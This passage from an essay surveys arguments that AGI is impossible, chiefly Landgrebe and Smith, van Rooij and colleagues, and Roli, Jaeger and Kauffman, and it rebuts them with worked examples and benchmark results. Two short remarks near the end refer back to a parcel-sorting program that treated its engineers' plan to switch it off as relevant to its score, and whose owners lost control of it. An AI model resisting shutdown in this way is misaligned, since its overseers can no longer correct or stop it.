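The weather and the stock market are standard examples. Landgrebe and Smith accept that we can model parts of such systems for limited purposes, but they deny that we can have a model "synoptic and adequate" enough to build a machine that emulates intelligence. They apply this to animals too, and say that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive abilities of a crow.

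The second edition, from 2025, adds a discussion of practical intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe this as an ability that works unconsciously and for which nobody could ever obtain training data. This is close to Denning's argument from tacit knowledge and is open to the same reply, that sensors can record what skilled people do even if those people can't describe it.

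In the book, Landgrebe and Smith also conclude that the singularity is impossible. They argue that a machine designing a more intelligent machine would at first need human help, and that only an AGI could persuade people to help. But a company that wants a better machine doesn't need persuading. Developers already use AI systems in AI research because they want the results.

### What kind of impossibility

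Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if we can't do it with today's technology, and physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. It is mathematically impossible if it requires solving a mathematical problem that has no solution, however good our data, computers and brains are. They claim AGI is impossible mainly in the mathematical sense, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

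One of their examples of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Another is the n-body problem, which is to find an exact formula for how several bodies move under one another's gravity. This example is awkward for them, because astronomers predict the movements of the planets very accurately without such a formula, by calculating them in small steps. Simon cites NASA's DART and OSIRIS-REx missions, which both reached asteroids, as a sign that people can often find a good enough approximation when they want one.

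Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the book shows at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith often write that no "existing" or "known" mathematics can model complex systems, which leaves open whether some future mathematics could. In the foreword, they answer that the necessary discoveries would have to be even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus. Smith makes the same comparison in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) and adds, "We are not holding our breath." It is reasonable to say this about something very unlikely, but nobody says it about a solution to the halting problem, because we have a proof that no discovery will help.

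Rapaport also notices that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough for reliable predictions. Under that definition, step 4 is automatically true, but Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the brain is such a system. If the seven features are the definition instead, it is fairly plausible that the brain is complex, but step 4 needs a proof. The argument works only if "complex" means the same thing in both steps.

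Rapaport adds that the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite, by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the view that they will never be understood. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that the textbook is about algorithms that run in nature, whose laws we can't work out, and not about algorithms in computers.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

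The 2026 paper makes the argument more exact by concentrating on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible runs. In symbols, if X<sub>t</sub> is what we observe at time t, then

(X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + … + X<sub>n</sub>) ÷ n → E[X] as n grows,

where E[X] is the average over all possible runs. Rolling a fair die is ergodic. If one person rolls it 6,000 times, the average will be close to 3.5, and if 6,000 people roll it once each, their average will be close to 3.5 as well.

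Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. Average wealth over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But over many rounds a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round.

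If everyone starts with $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three in four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average has risen to about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about one in seven players is ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

The gamble shows why it matters to use the right average, but it can still be modelled, as we have just done with a few lines of arithmetic. A simple program can even make money from it by staking only a quarter of its wealth each round. A win then multiplies its wealth by 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.125, and a loss by 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. Together they multiply it by 1.0125, which is about 0.6% growth a round.

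| | Staking everything | Staking a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per round, averaged over all players | 5% | 1.25% |
| Growth per round for a typical player | −5.1% | 0.6% |
| Typical wealth after 100 rounds, starting from $100 | $0.52 | $186 |

The two growth rates still differ when the program bets a quarter of its wealth, so its wealth is still non-ergodic. The program does well anyway, without needing intelligence.

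Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, where we may not find any regular pattern to exploit. The caveat is fair, but it means that non-ergodicity alone doesn't put a system beyond mathematics. They would have to show that some other feature of real systems does.

Their own physical example raises the same difficulty. They say that the particles in an idealised bottle of water at rest move ergodically, but stop doing so if somebody heats the bottle. Yet we can easily estimate when a kettle will boil without tracking individual molecules. Heating a litre of water from 20°C to 100°C takes about 335,000 joules, so a 2,000-watt kettle needs just under three minutes if no heat escapes.

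### From non-ergodicity to distribution shift

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the situations a machine encounters will always differ from its training data. We can expect a trained program to do as well on new examples as on its training data if both come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is equally common in both. If the distributions differ, there is a distribution shift, and good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance on new examples. For instance, a spam filter trained on old emails may miss a new kind of fraud.

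Non-ergodicity and distribution shift can each occur without the other. For example, a bag holds two coins, one with heads on both sides and the other with tails on both sides. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. The average over all possible runs is half heads, but any single run is all heads or all tails, so the process is non-ergodic. A program trained on many runs can learn that each toss matches the last, and it will then predict every toss after the first correctly. New runs come from the same distribution as the old ones, so there is no distribution shift.

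If the same year of weather repeated forever, the long-run average temperature would equal the average over all possible starting dates, so the temperature would be ergodic. But a program trained only on July's weather would still predict January's badly.

The connection Landgrebe and Smith want to make is stronger when there is only one run to learn from. A program that had watched a single run with the two-headed coin would have no reason to expect tails. Human history is also a single run, and its past may be a poor guide to its future. But people have only one history to learn from too, so this can't by itself explain why they would do better than machines.

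Landgrebe and Smith think that people manage better, because the brain can respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation". They call this ability intelligence. Yet evolution and years of learning have prepared every adult brain, and people often respond badly to what is new to them, as many do when they first drive on ice. A machine without a guarantee may also do well or badly in a new situation. We can't tell which from statistical theory, so we have to test the machine.

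### The universal approximation theorem

In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, there is a neural network with one hidden layer that stays within that margin. A continuous function turns inputs into outputs without sudden jumps. Some defenders of AGI use this theorem to argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what we perceive to what we do, some network can approximate it as closely as we like.

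Suppose we want a network to calculate x² for every x between 0 and 1. One common kind of network can do this approximately by joining straight lines. With ten lines of equal width, the error is at most 0.0025, and with a hundred, at most 0.000025. But the theorem does not limit the error outside the chosen range. If the last of the ten lines simply continues, the network's answer for x = 10 is 18.1, when it should be 100.

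Landgrebe and Smith make three replies to the argument from the universal approximation theorem. First, the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will ever find it. Second, it covers only a fixed range of inputs, whereas life keeps producing inputs outside that range. Third, it applies only if there is a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that there is one for intelligence.

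The first two replies are right, and they are enough to show that the theorem doesn't prove AGI possible. The doubt about a stable function is less convincing, because a fixed rule can produce different behaviour in different circumstances. The rule "take an umbrella if it looks like rain" never changes, but people who follow it don't carry an umbrella every day. In any case, refuting an argument for AGI doesn't show that AGI is impossible. Other critics have tried to prove that finding the right network would take an impossibly long computing time.

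### What the software tests show

Whether training finds good enough networks in practice is a question for experiment, and many people think rising scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, have answered it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the benchmarks are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system must change the code to solve each problem, and the project's own automatic tests check whether it succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, the best systems scored nearly 80%.

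In February 2026, OpenAI announced it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests the solutions were in their training data.

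Landgrebe and Smith cite both findings as reasons to distrust the scores, but only the memorised solutions support their view that the scores exaggerate what machines can do. A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is.

They also point to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer, harder problems that its designers tried to keep out of training data. Leading models scored only about 23% when it came out in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the harder problems explain some of the drop, but still call the contrast striking.

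Their 23% figure is now out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen to 80.3%, but it also judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. If that many tasks in the public part are broken, the 80.3% must include some successes on broken tasks, so it isn't a clean measure of skill. Models may also have seen some of the public problems in training. Even so, the older figure is no longer good evidence that machines can't handle problems of this kind.

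Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever be an AGI. They say it would be a mistake to think that faulty benchmarks vindicate them, because an audit can only reveal flaws in particular tests. They also accept that models achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to resist memorisation, and that language models are very useful to programmers who check the output carefully.

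Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that researchers keep renewing with material no developer can train for, because they think machines can't cope with anything absent from their training. The prediction is useful because a machine that passed such tests would count heavily against their argument. Failure would reveal a weakness in that machine's design, but wouldn't show that every other design must fail too.

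### Simulating a brain

Another argument for AGI relies on physics. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he proposed a universal quantum computer, which can. The brain is a finite physical system, so if Deutsch is right, a computer could in principle simulate one. Chalmers's argument from brain emulation reaches a similar conclusion without requiring a perfect simulation.

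Landgrebe and Smith first reply, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture and not a theorem. They then argue that nobody could set up the simulation. It would require the equations for a particular brain, the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Even at one byte per particle, the starting state would fill 100 trillion terabytes, and we have no way to measure it.

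That obstacle is a practical one, though nobody is likely to overcome it. Landgrebe and Smith say they don't claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable "once known", and they describe the models we would need as unobtainable "in practice". This is a weaker claim than the mathematical impossibility they announced in the book. It makes simulating a brain like the search through 300 switches, out of reach in practice but not in principle.

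The obstacle also matters only if the simulation has to follow every particle. A cup of coffee alters a vast number of particles in the brain, and the person who drank it can still do arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence needs the entire system, because drugs and brain diseases that disturb only part of it do harm. These cases show that some disturbances matter greatly, but not that a model has to include everything.

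Landgrebe and Smith's last reply is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events, so it would not predict an open environment. But a person also lives through only one course of events and can't predict the environment either. If a simulated brain did as well as the original, it would have human-level intelligence without being able to predict an open environment.

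### Matching people without copying them

The most disputed step in the book is the claim that we can only get human-level intelligence by emulating the human neurocognitive system. Simon thinks "emulate" could mean either copying an individual so exactly that we can predict what that individual will do, or producing something new of the same kind. We can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though we can't build one that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. Someone who hopes to survive death as a computer program may need an exact copy, but an AGI only has to be another system with human-level intelligence.

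A very small program shows the difference. It takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 1 minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. If we start at 0.3, we get about 0.05 after 14 steps. If we start at 0.3001, we get almost exactly 1. So if we know the starting number of someone else's run to only three decimal places, we can't predict its value after 14 steps. But we can easily start our own run, and it will be just as chaotic.

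Simon adds that neural networks already have several of the seven features. During training, a network's weights keep changing and can get stuck in one region of possible settings, which makes the process non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith have replied to such examples that a program may produce output resembling a complex system's without being one. Even if so, a program can produce a correct proof without being a complex system.

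Rapaport also argues that the goal of AI research is to find out how much of thinking a computer can do, which doesn't require reproducing a brain. There is no generic human brain to copy anyway. People vary in intelligence, so a machine only needs to fall somewhere within the human range.

Simon asks whether individuals really cope with complex systems such as hurricanes or stock market crashes. If they do, they use rough and often mistaken models, and computer models of hurricanes are among the best we have. So a machine could cope as well as people do without a complete model. If coping requires a complete model, people can't cope any more than machines can.

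Rapaport finds the same excessive standard in the book's discussion of self-driving cars, where Landgrebe and Smith call for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. No human driver offers that, so a more useful test would be whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection, and say the argument about coping is Simon's, not theirs. In their view, we can't model even a foraging parrot mastering a new situation, however rough the model. Elsewhere, though, they allow that a machine can partly emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather. A forecast leaves out nearly everything happening in the atmosphere, but we can still learn more about tomorrow from it than from looking at the sky.

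AlphaZero surpassed the best human Go players even though nobody had a model of how their brains work. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such methods suit only narrow problems with fixed rules, and that most of life isn't like that. This is a good reason to expect other problems to be harder for machines, but it doesn't show that solving them requires a model of the brain.

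## Arguments from computing cost and from biology, 2022 to 2026

Landgrebe and Smith pointed out that training might never find a neural network that behaves as people do, even if one exists. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues have tried to prove that no learning method can find one in a feasible time. The biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli think more time wouldn't help, because living things can do something that no algorithm can.

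### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give the proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AGI by machine learning. Ingenia can use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and has error-free, unbiased data on human behaviour. They also grant that human thinking is a kind of computation, so an algorithm that behaves as people do must exist. Ingenia only has to find that algorithm or one that comes close enough.

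The data consist of pairs, each with a situation and something a person might do in it. For example, a friend says she has failed an exam, and the person says "I'm sorry". Let D be the distribution of these pairs, meaning how often each one turns up. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find an algorithm A, with a program no longer than some fixed limit, for which

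Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be something a person might do. The left side has to exceed this fraction by a margin of at least ε(n), where n is the length of the longest description of a situation. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 ÷ n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed number d.

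Suppose a person might show 50 of 1,000 possible behaviours, so that picking at random succeeds 5% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1 ÷ n<sup>2</sup>, A needs to succeed only 5.01% of the time. Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of finding such an algorithm isn't negligible. This is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, so it would be surprising if nobody could meet it.

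### Why learning might take too long

If we describe a situation by answering n yes-or-no questions, each extra question doubles the number of possible descriptions. Twenty questions give about a million descriptions, and 300 give 2<sup>300</sup>, as many as the 300 switches have settings. A method that had to consider all of these would never finish in practice, while one that needed only n<sup>2</sup> steps would finish after 90,000.

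Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. Like most results of this kind, theirs depends on an assumption that computer scientists widely believe but haven't proved. The assumption is that some problems have solutions we can check quickly but can't find quickly, even with methods that make random choices.

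They use a standard technique called reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve Ingenia's problem could also solve another problem already known to be hard. The other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive examples of strings of bits, each with the answer 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to find out which. The reduction works roughly like this:

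1. Suppose that Ingenia has a learning method that always works.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the answers as "behaviours".
3. If a perfect short program exists, the method will find a program that does better than chance.
4. If no short program beats chance, the method can't find one that does.
5. Test whatever program it finds on new examples. The score reveals which half of the promise is true.
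6. So Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since nobody can do that, no such method exists.

For instance, a program that is right 51% of the time will get about 51,000 out of 100,000 new examples right. Coin tossing will get about 50,000 right and hardly ever as many as 50,500, so the two are easy to tell apart.

If the proof applied to human behaviour, it would show that nobody can reliably train a human-like AI on human data in a feasible time. Van Rooij and colleagues claim only that such an AI is out of reach in practice, not that it is impossible in principle. They also predict that an AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call current systems "decoys".

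Language models already do far better than random guessing at continuing what people have written. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that this performance can't scale up to more complex situations. Their theorem is about how difficulty grows with n, so success at one size doesn't refute it. But for the same reason, we can't use it to work out the size at which the problem becomes too hard, and that size could be well beyond the situations people deal with.

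### Hard in general, easy in particular

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy raises a more serious objection, that the letter D changes meaning during the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia, but in their proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn all such distributions, which computer scientists already knew in outline. It doesn't show that human behaviour is among the hard ones to learn.

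A puzzle about party guests illustrates the difference. Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan may each come or stay away, and the host has four conditions:

- Ann or Ben must come.
- If Ann comes, Cat must come.
- Cat and Dan can't both come.
- Ben or Dan must come.

If Ann comes, then Cat must come, so Dan must stay away, so Ben must come. This settles every guest and meets every condition. If we had reached a contradiction, we would have tried the case where Ann stays away. Each condition mentions only two guests, so settling one often settles the other, and we never need to try more than two possibilities for any guest. Even with 300 guests, a computer would finish almost at once.

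Now suppose that a condition may mention three guests, as in "Ann, Ben or Cat must come". If Ann stays away, we still don't know which of Ben and Cat will come. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every list of this kind, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. With 300 guests, a host might have to consider up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. But this difficulty doesn't affect a host whose conditions all happen to mention only two guests. Guerzhoy uses the same two problems, which computer scientists call 2-SAT and SAT, to explain what is missing from the proof.

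He also tries the proof on tasks that machines can learn. Its mathematics doesn't refer to people, so "human-like AI" could be replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that this task is intractable too, although neural networks have learned to do it. The same would be true of deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A greyscale picture with a million dots has 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> possible versions, yet a program can learn this rule from a few examples, because a task with a huge number of possible situations isn't hard to learn if they all follow a simple pattern.

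Human behaviour has many patterns. Chess players make legal moves, and people usually speak in sentences. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that these patterns are enough to make behaviour learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

The same objection weakens van Rooij and colleagues' argument that real engineers have worse data and fewer methods than Ingenia, so their task must be at least as hard. Ingenia must also find a method that copes with every distribution, which no real engineer has to do.

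They grant that human thinking is computation, so the limit they did prove applies to people too. People became intelligent without being able to learn every distribution, which is a difficulty for their argument.

### Attempts at repair

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions from which a computer can draw examples quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this still includes a great deal that no human would do. A computer can quickly produce examples from a cryptographic function, for instance, but such functions are designed so that nobody can work out the rule from the examples.

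A defender might answer that people can carry out such procedures too, with pencil and paper. Suppose a spy encrypts messages by shifting each letter by a random amount from a secret pad, and uses each page only once. Neither a machine nor a person could learn to predict the encrypted text from the messages alone, so the machine's failure wouldn't show that it is less capable than people. If the data included the pad and the spy's working, the task might become easy. To repair the proof this way, the defender would have to find a part of human behaviour that matters for intelligence and that machines can't learn.

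They would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suited photographs. We may never find a design that suits human behaviour as a whole, but Guerzhoy points out that nobody has proved we can't.

No repaired proof seems to have appeared by late 2026. In June of that year, van Rooij and Guest repeated the original result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists against using AI instead of thinking about their subject. Their advice may be good even if the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour.

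Guerzhoy (2026) added an argument from evolution in a workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If no physical process can feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then either the assumption behind the theorem is wrong or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a good reply to the claim that human-level intelligence is intractable however it comes about, and the abstract of the 2024 paper comes close to that claim. It is a weaker reply to the theorem, which is about learning from samples of human behaviour, because evolution didn't produce people that way.

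In *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), Mineault, Griffiths and Escola make the more modest claim that some brain functions shape what we do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Their examples include remembering particular events, knowing how sure to be, and learning throughout life. They think this explains why AI systems' abilities are so uneven, and they find that benchmarks and large collections of brain data mostly cover abilities that machines have already mastered. They propose research to fill the gap, so they evidently don't regard it as permanent.

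### New uses for a screwdriver

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a biological argument that doesn't depend on how long a computation takes. It starts from what psychologists call affordances, the things an organism's surroundings allow it to do. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a mouse can hide behind and an insect can land on.

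A screwdriver is for turning screws, but people also use one to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Roli and colleagues call the number of uses indefinite, rather than infinite, because nobody can say in advance what all the uses are. We also can't derive one use from another. A screwdriver turns a screw because its tip fits the slot, but it opens a tin because it is long and stiff, so someone who knew only about screws would have no reason to think of tins.

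The argument then goes as follows:

1. A general intelligence must be able to find new uses for things, as people do when they stop a leak with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance or deduce them from the uses already known.
3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its programmers have defined, and with whatever follows from them.
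4. So an algorithm can't find uses that are new in this sense.
5. So no algorithm can be an AGI.

Roli and colleagues compare a program to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, but how they join is fixed. With sticky tape and a knife, we can join them anywhere and cut them into any shape, and no list of parts covers everything we might make. Kauffman and Roli had already argued in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021) that even set theory doesn't apply to affordances.

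They accept that powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities" may be possible. They also limit their conclusion to machines equivalent to Turing machines, and suggest that engineers might avoid this limit by building robots out of living cells. So, like Searle, they rule out only one way of making an artificial mind.

### Options that nobody listed

An algorithm doesn't need a list of options if it can generate them. No programmer has listed every possible chess game, but a program with the rules for how the pieces move can play games nobody has seen before.

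The same is true of the screwdriver. Suppose a program has the goal of lifting a tight lid. It has no information about what people do with screwdrivers, but it does have the law of the lever and a description of this one as a stiff steel rod 20 cm long. It can find the use without anyone listing it, by calculating that if the rod rests on the rim of the tin half a centimetre from its tip, a push on the handle will lift the lid with 39 times the force (19.5 ÷ 0.5).

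Roli and colleagues anticipate part of this. They agree that a program could work out how to open a coconut on the corner of an engine block if it knew that the corner was hard and sharp and that hard, sharp things break coconuts. They say this use would not be truly new, because it was implicit in what the program already knew. But by that standard, people don't seem to find new uses either. Every use of the screwdriver in their list follows from its shape, stiffness and weight, together with what somebody wants to do. To show a difference between people and machines, they need a use that people can find but that doesn't follow from such facts.

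The Lego example has the same weakness. Designers already use programs that describe solid shapes by the positions of points and surfaces. A brick cut at an odd angle can be described in the same vocabulary with different numbers.

Their argument is stronger when they ask how a machine would know which facts matter. A robot that bumps into an engine block learns that the block is heavy, grey, oily and sharp, but gets no sign that the sharpness will help with the coconut. If the task takes several steps, the robot may not notice that it is getting closer until it succeeds. Suppose it can make 50 different moves and needs four of them in the right order. With no sign of progress before the end, it may have to try 50<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25 million, sequences. If it can tell after each move whether that move was right, it needs at most 200 tries.

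So a robot needs a good way of telling promising steps from useless ones, and we can't assume that one will always be available. This makes searching well difficult, but it doesn't prove that no algorithm can do it. Learning from experience is one way to search better. The robotics review *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a system that would record how objects responded when it handled them, and use those records to work out what else it could do with them. This is only a proposal, but it shows that step 3 leaves out a possibility, which is that programmers can give a machine a way of acquiring concepts without choosing the concepts.

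*Emergence of Organisms*, a 2020 paper on affordances, describes a robot that benefits from accidental damage. While sweeping a floor with bumps near its charging sockets, the robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, which helps it reach the sockets faster. A program that compared charging times before and after the accident could learn to make use of the dent.

Roli and colleagues respond to the example of learning systems by arguing that designers still choose what data a system receives and what counts as improvement. This is usually true, but a designer who rewards a robot for opening coconuts has not told it how to open them. Their reply therefore shifts the argument from finding new uses to choosing goals.

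### Jaeger on agency

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman think an algorithm can't find what matters because nothing matters to it. A living cell dies if it stops rebuilding the parts that keep it going, so some things are good or bad for the cell itself. They say the output of an AI "agent" depends entirely on its inputs, and none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* observes that a language model does have such a history in its trained weights and the text it has already processed, and that what it does next depends on both. This answers the complaint about history but not the point about self-maintenance, because a language model doesn't rebuild its own chips.

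Jaeger has put more weight on self-maintenance since then. His *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), which he co-wrote, goes further and argues that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism picks out what is relevant to it. In Brain Inspired's interview *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (July 2026), he still described this as a basic difference between organisms and AI. He also argued there that we can't gradually replace ourselves with machine parts. If that argument works, it would count against Chalmers's example of the surgeons who swap neurons for chips.

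A machine that doesn't have to keep itself alive plausibly has no interests of its own, but it may still be able to tell what is relevant to a goal that somebody gives it. A doctor can judge which symptoms matter to a patient's recovery, even though the doctor's own life isn't at stake. The parcel-sorting program had no stake in its own survival, yet it identified the engineers' plan to switch it off as relevant to its score.

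Roli and colleagues acknowledge "one final, and quite serious" objection, that we may be unable to distinguish true agency from an algorithm that mimics it. They answer that their account explains living things better than one that treats organisms as input–output devices. Even if it does, an algorithm we couldn't distinguish from a true agent would have to find new uses for things as well as an organism does. Their argument would then be about what agency is, as Searle's was about understanding, and would not establish a limit on what machines can achieve.

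In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to identify 23 constraints on general intelligence. One is that a system's symbols must connect to things in the world. Without this connection, he adds, an agent couldn't be a witness or sign a contract. He argues that the constraints can't be reduced to one another, so neither larger models nor any single design improvement will be enough to produce AGI.

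Bakshi doesn't claim that AGI is impossible, and he offers five predictions that tests could refute. But his conclusion about single improvements doesn't follow even if the constraints are separate. Fuel economy and braking distance can't be defined in terms of each other, but making a car lighter improves both. We would have to test whether larger models or a new design improve several of Bakshi's 23 properties at once.

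### A superintelligence unlike us

Van Rooij and colleagues define success as doing what a person might do, so their theorem is a poor guide to superintelligence. If a machine found a brilliant chess move that no human would play, the move would lie outside B<sub>s</sub> and count as a failure. A machine can also learn without human data, as AlphaZero did. To rule out a superhuman engineer or mathematician, van Rooij and colleagues would need a theorem about learning to do engineering or mathematics well, whether or not the machine does it as people do.

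Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, recommend considering both intelligence and psychology when discussing "human-like" AI. The distinction is useful here because a machine could meet Good's definition without sharing our moods, habits or mistakes.

The argument from new uses is broader, because if it worked it would apply to every algorithm. It would also matter for an intelligence explosion, since a machine that could never discover new uses for things would be a limited designer of other machines. For example, engineers designed graphics chips to draw pictures for video games, and AI researchers later found that the same chips were very good at training neural networks. But the chips suit both jobs because both need a great many multiplications at once, and a program could notice this by comparing the two calculations.

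A machine can also design other machines without choosing its own goals, since its owners can ask it for a faster chip or a better learning method. Roli and colleagues warn that humans might not be able to control an AGI that sets its own goals. Owners can also lose control of a program that keeps the goal they gave it, as the parcel depot's owners did.

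## The disbelief tested against AI systems and expert opinion, 2023 to 2026

Since the 1960s, critics of AI have made many claims that no computer can do a particular task. A computer could refute such a claim by doing the task, and the systems released since ChatGPT have tested many of these claims.

A single success refutes the claim that no machine can do X, as long as the machine did X rather than repeating an answer from its training data. A failure proves much less, because the cause may lie in the particular system or in the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI ran the model again with settings that kept its reasoning and summarised older material, and reported a score of 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6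 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. So the official score didn't show the limit of that model, let alone of machines in general.

We can't tell whether a machine understands anything from whether it passes or fails a test. In 1950, Turing listed things that people said a machine could never do, including learning from experience, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream. We can test the first two but not the third, because a machine could eat the strawberries and praise them without enjoying them.

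### The record of "computers cannot"

| Who and when | What computers supposedly could not do | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas, 1961 | Prove their own Gödel sentence, if they are consistent | Still stands, because it follows from a theorem |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Translate in context, solve riddles or recognise distorted patterns | They now do all three |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | Beat everyone at chess with a program that only plays chess | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
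| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | Converse convincingly | GPT-4.5 passed for human in five-minute chats in 2025, but nobody has shown this for conversations of any length |
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | Learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Language models now answer such questions correctly |
| Gary Marcus, 2022 | Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen by 2029 | Still stands |
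| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 | Match the general cognitive abilities of a crow | Still stands |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | Solve unfamiliar games in as few moves as people do | GPT-6 Astra did so in September 2026 |

Several of the failed claims rested on a mistake about what the task required. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, thought a program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

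LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn his example from text. He said this on a popular podcast, so the example may be in later models' training data, but those models also handle variants with other objects and surfaces. Their answers refute his claim about what a model can learn to say, though he could still argue that a robot needs a different kind of knowledge to clear the table.

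Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised deep learning, offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029: cook, follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Landgrebe and Smith's claim about the crow has no deadline, so a success could refute it, but it could never be confirmed, however many attempts failed.

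The table overrepresents critics' wrong predictions, because people enjoy quoting them. Believers have a poor record too. A computer beat the world chess champion thirty years later than Simon predicted, and nobody has yet built the ultraintelligent machine that Good expected.

### Research mathematics

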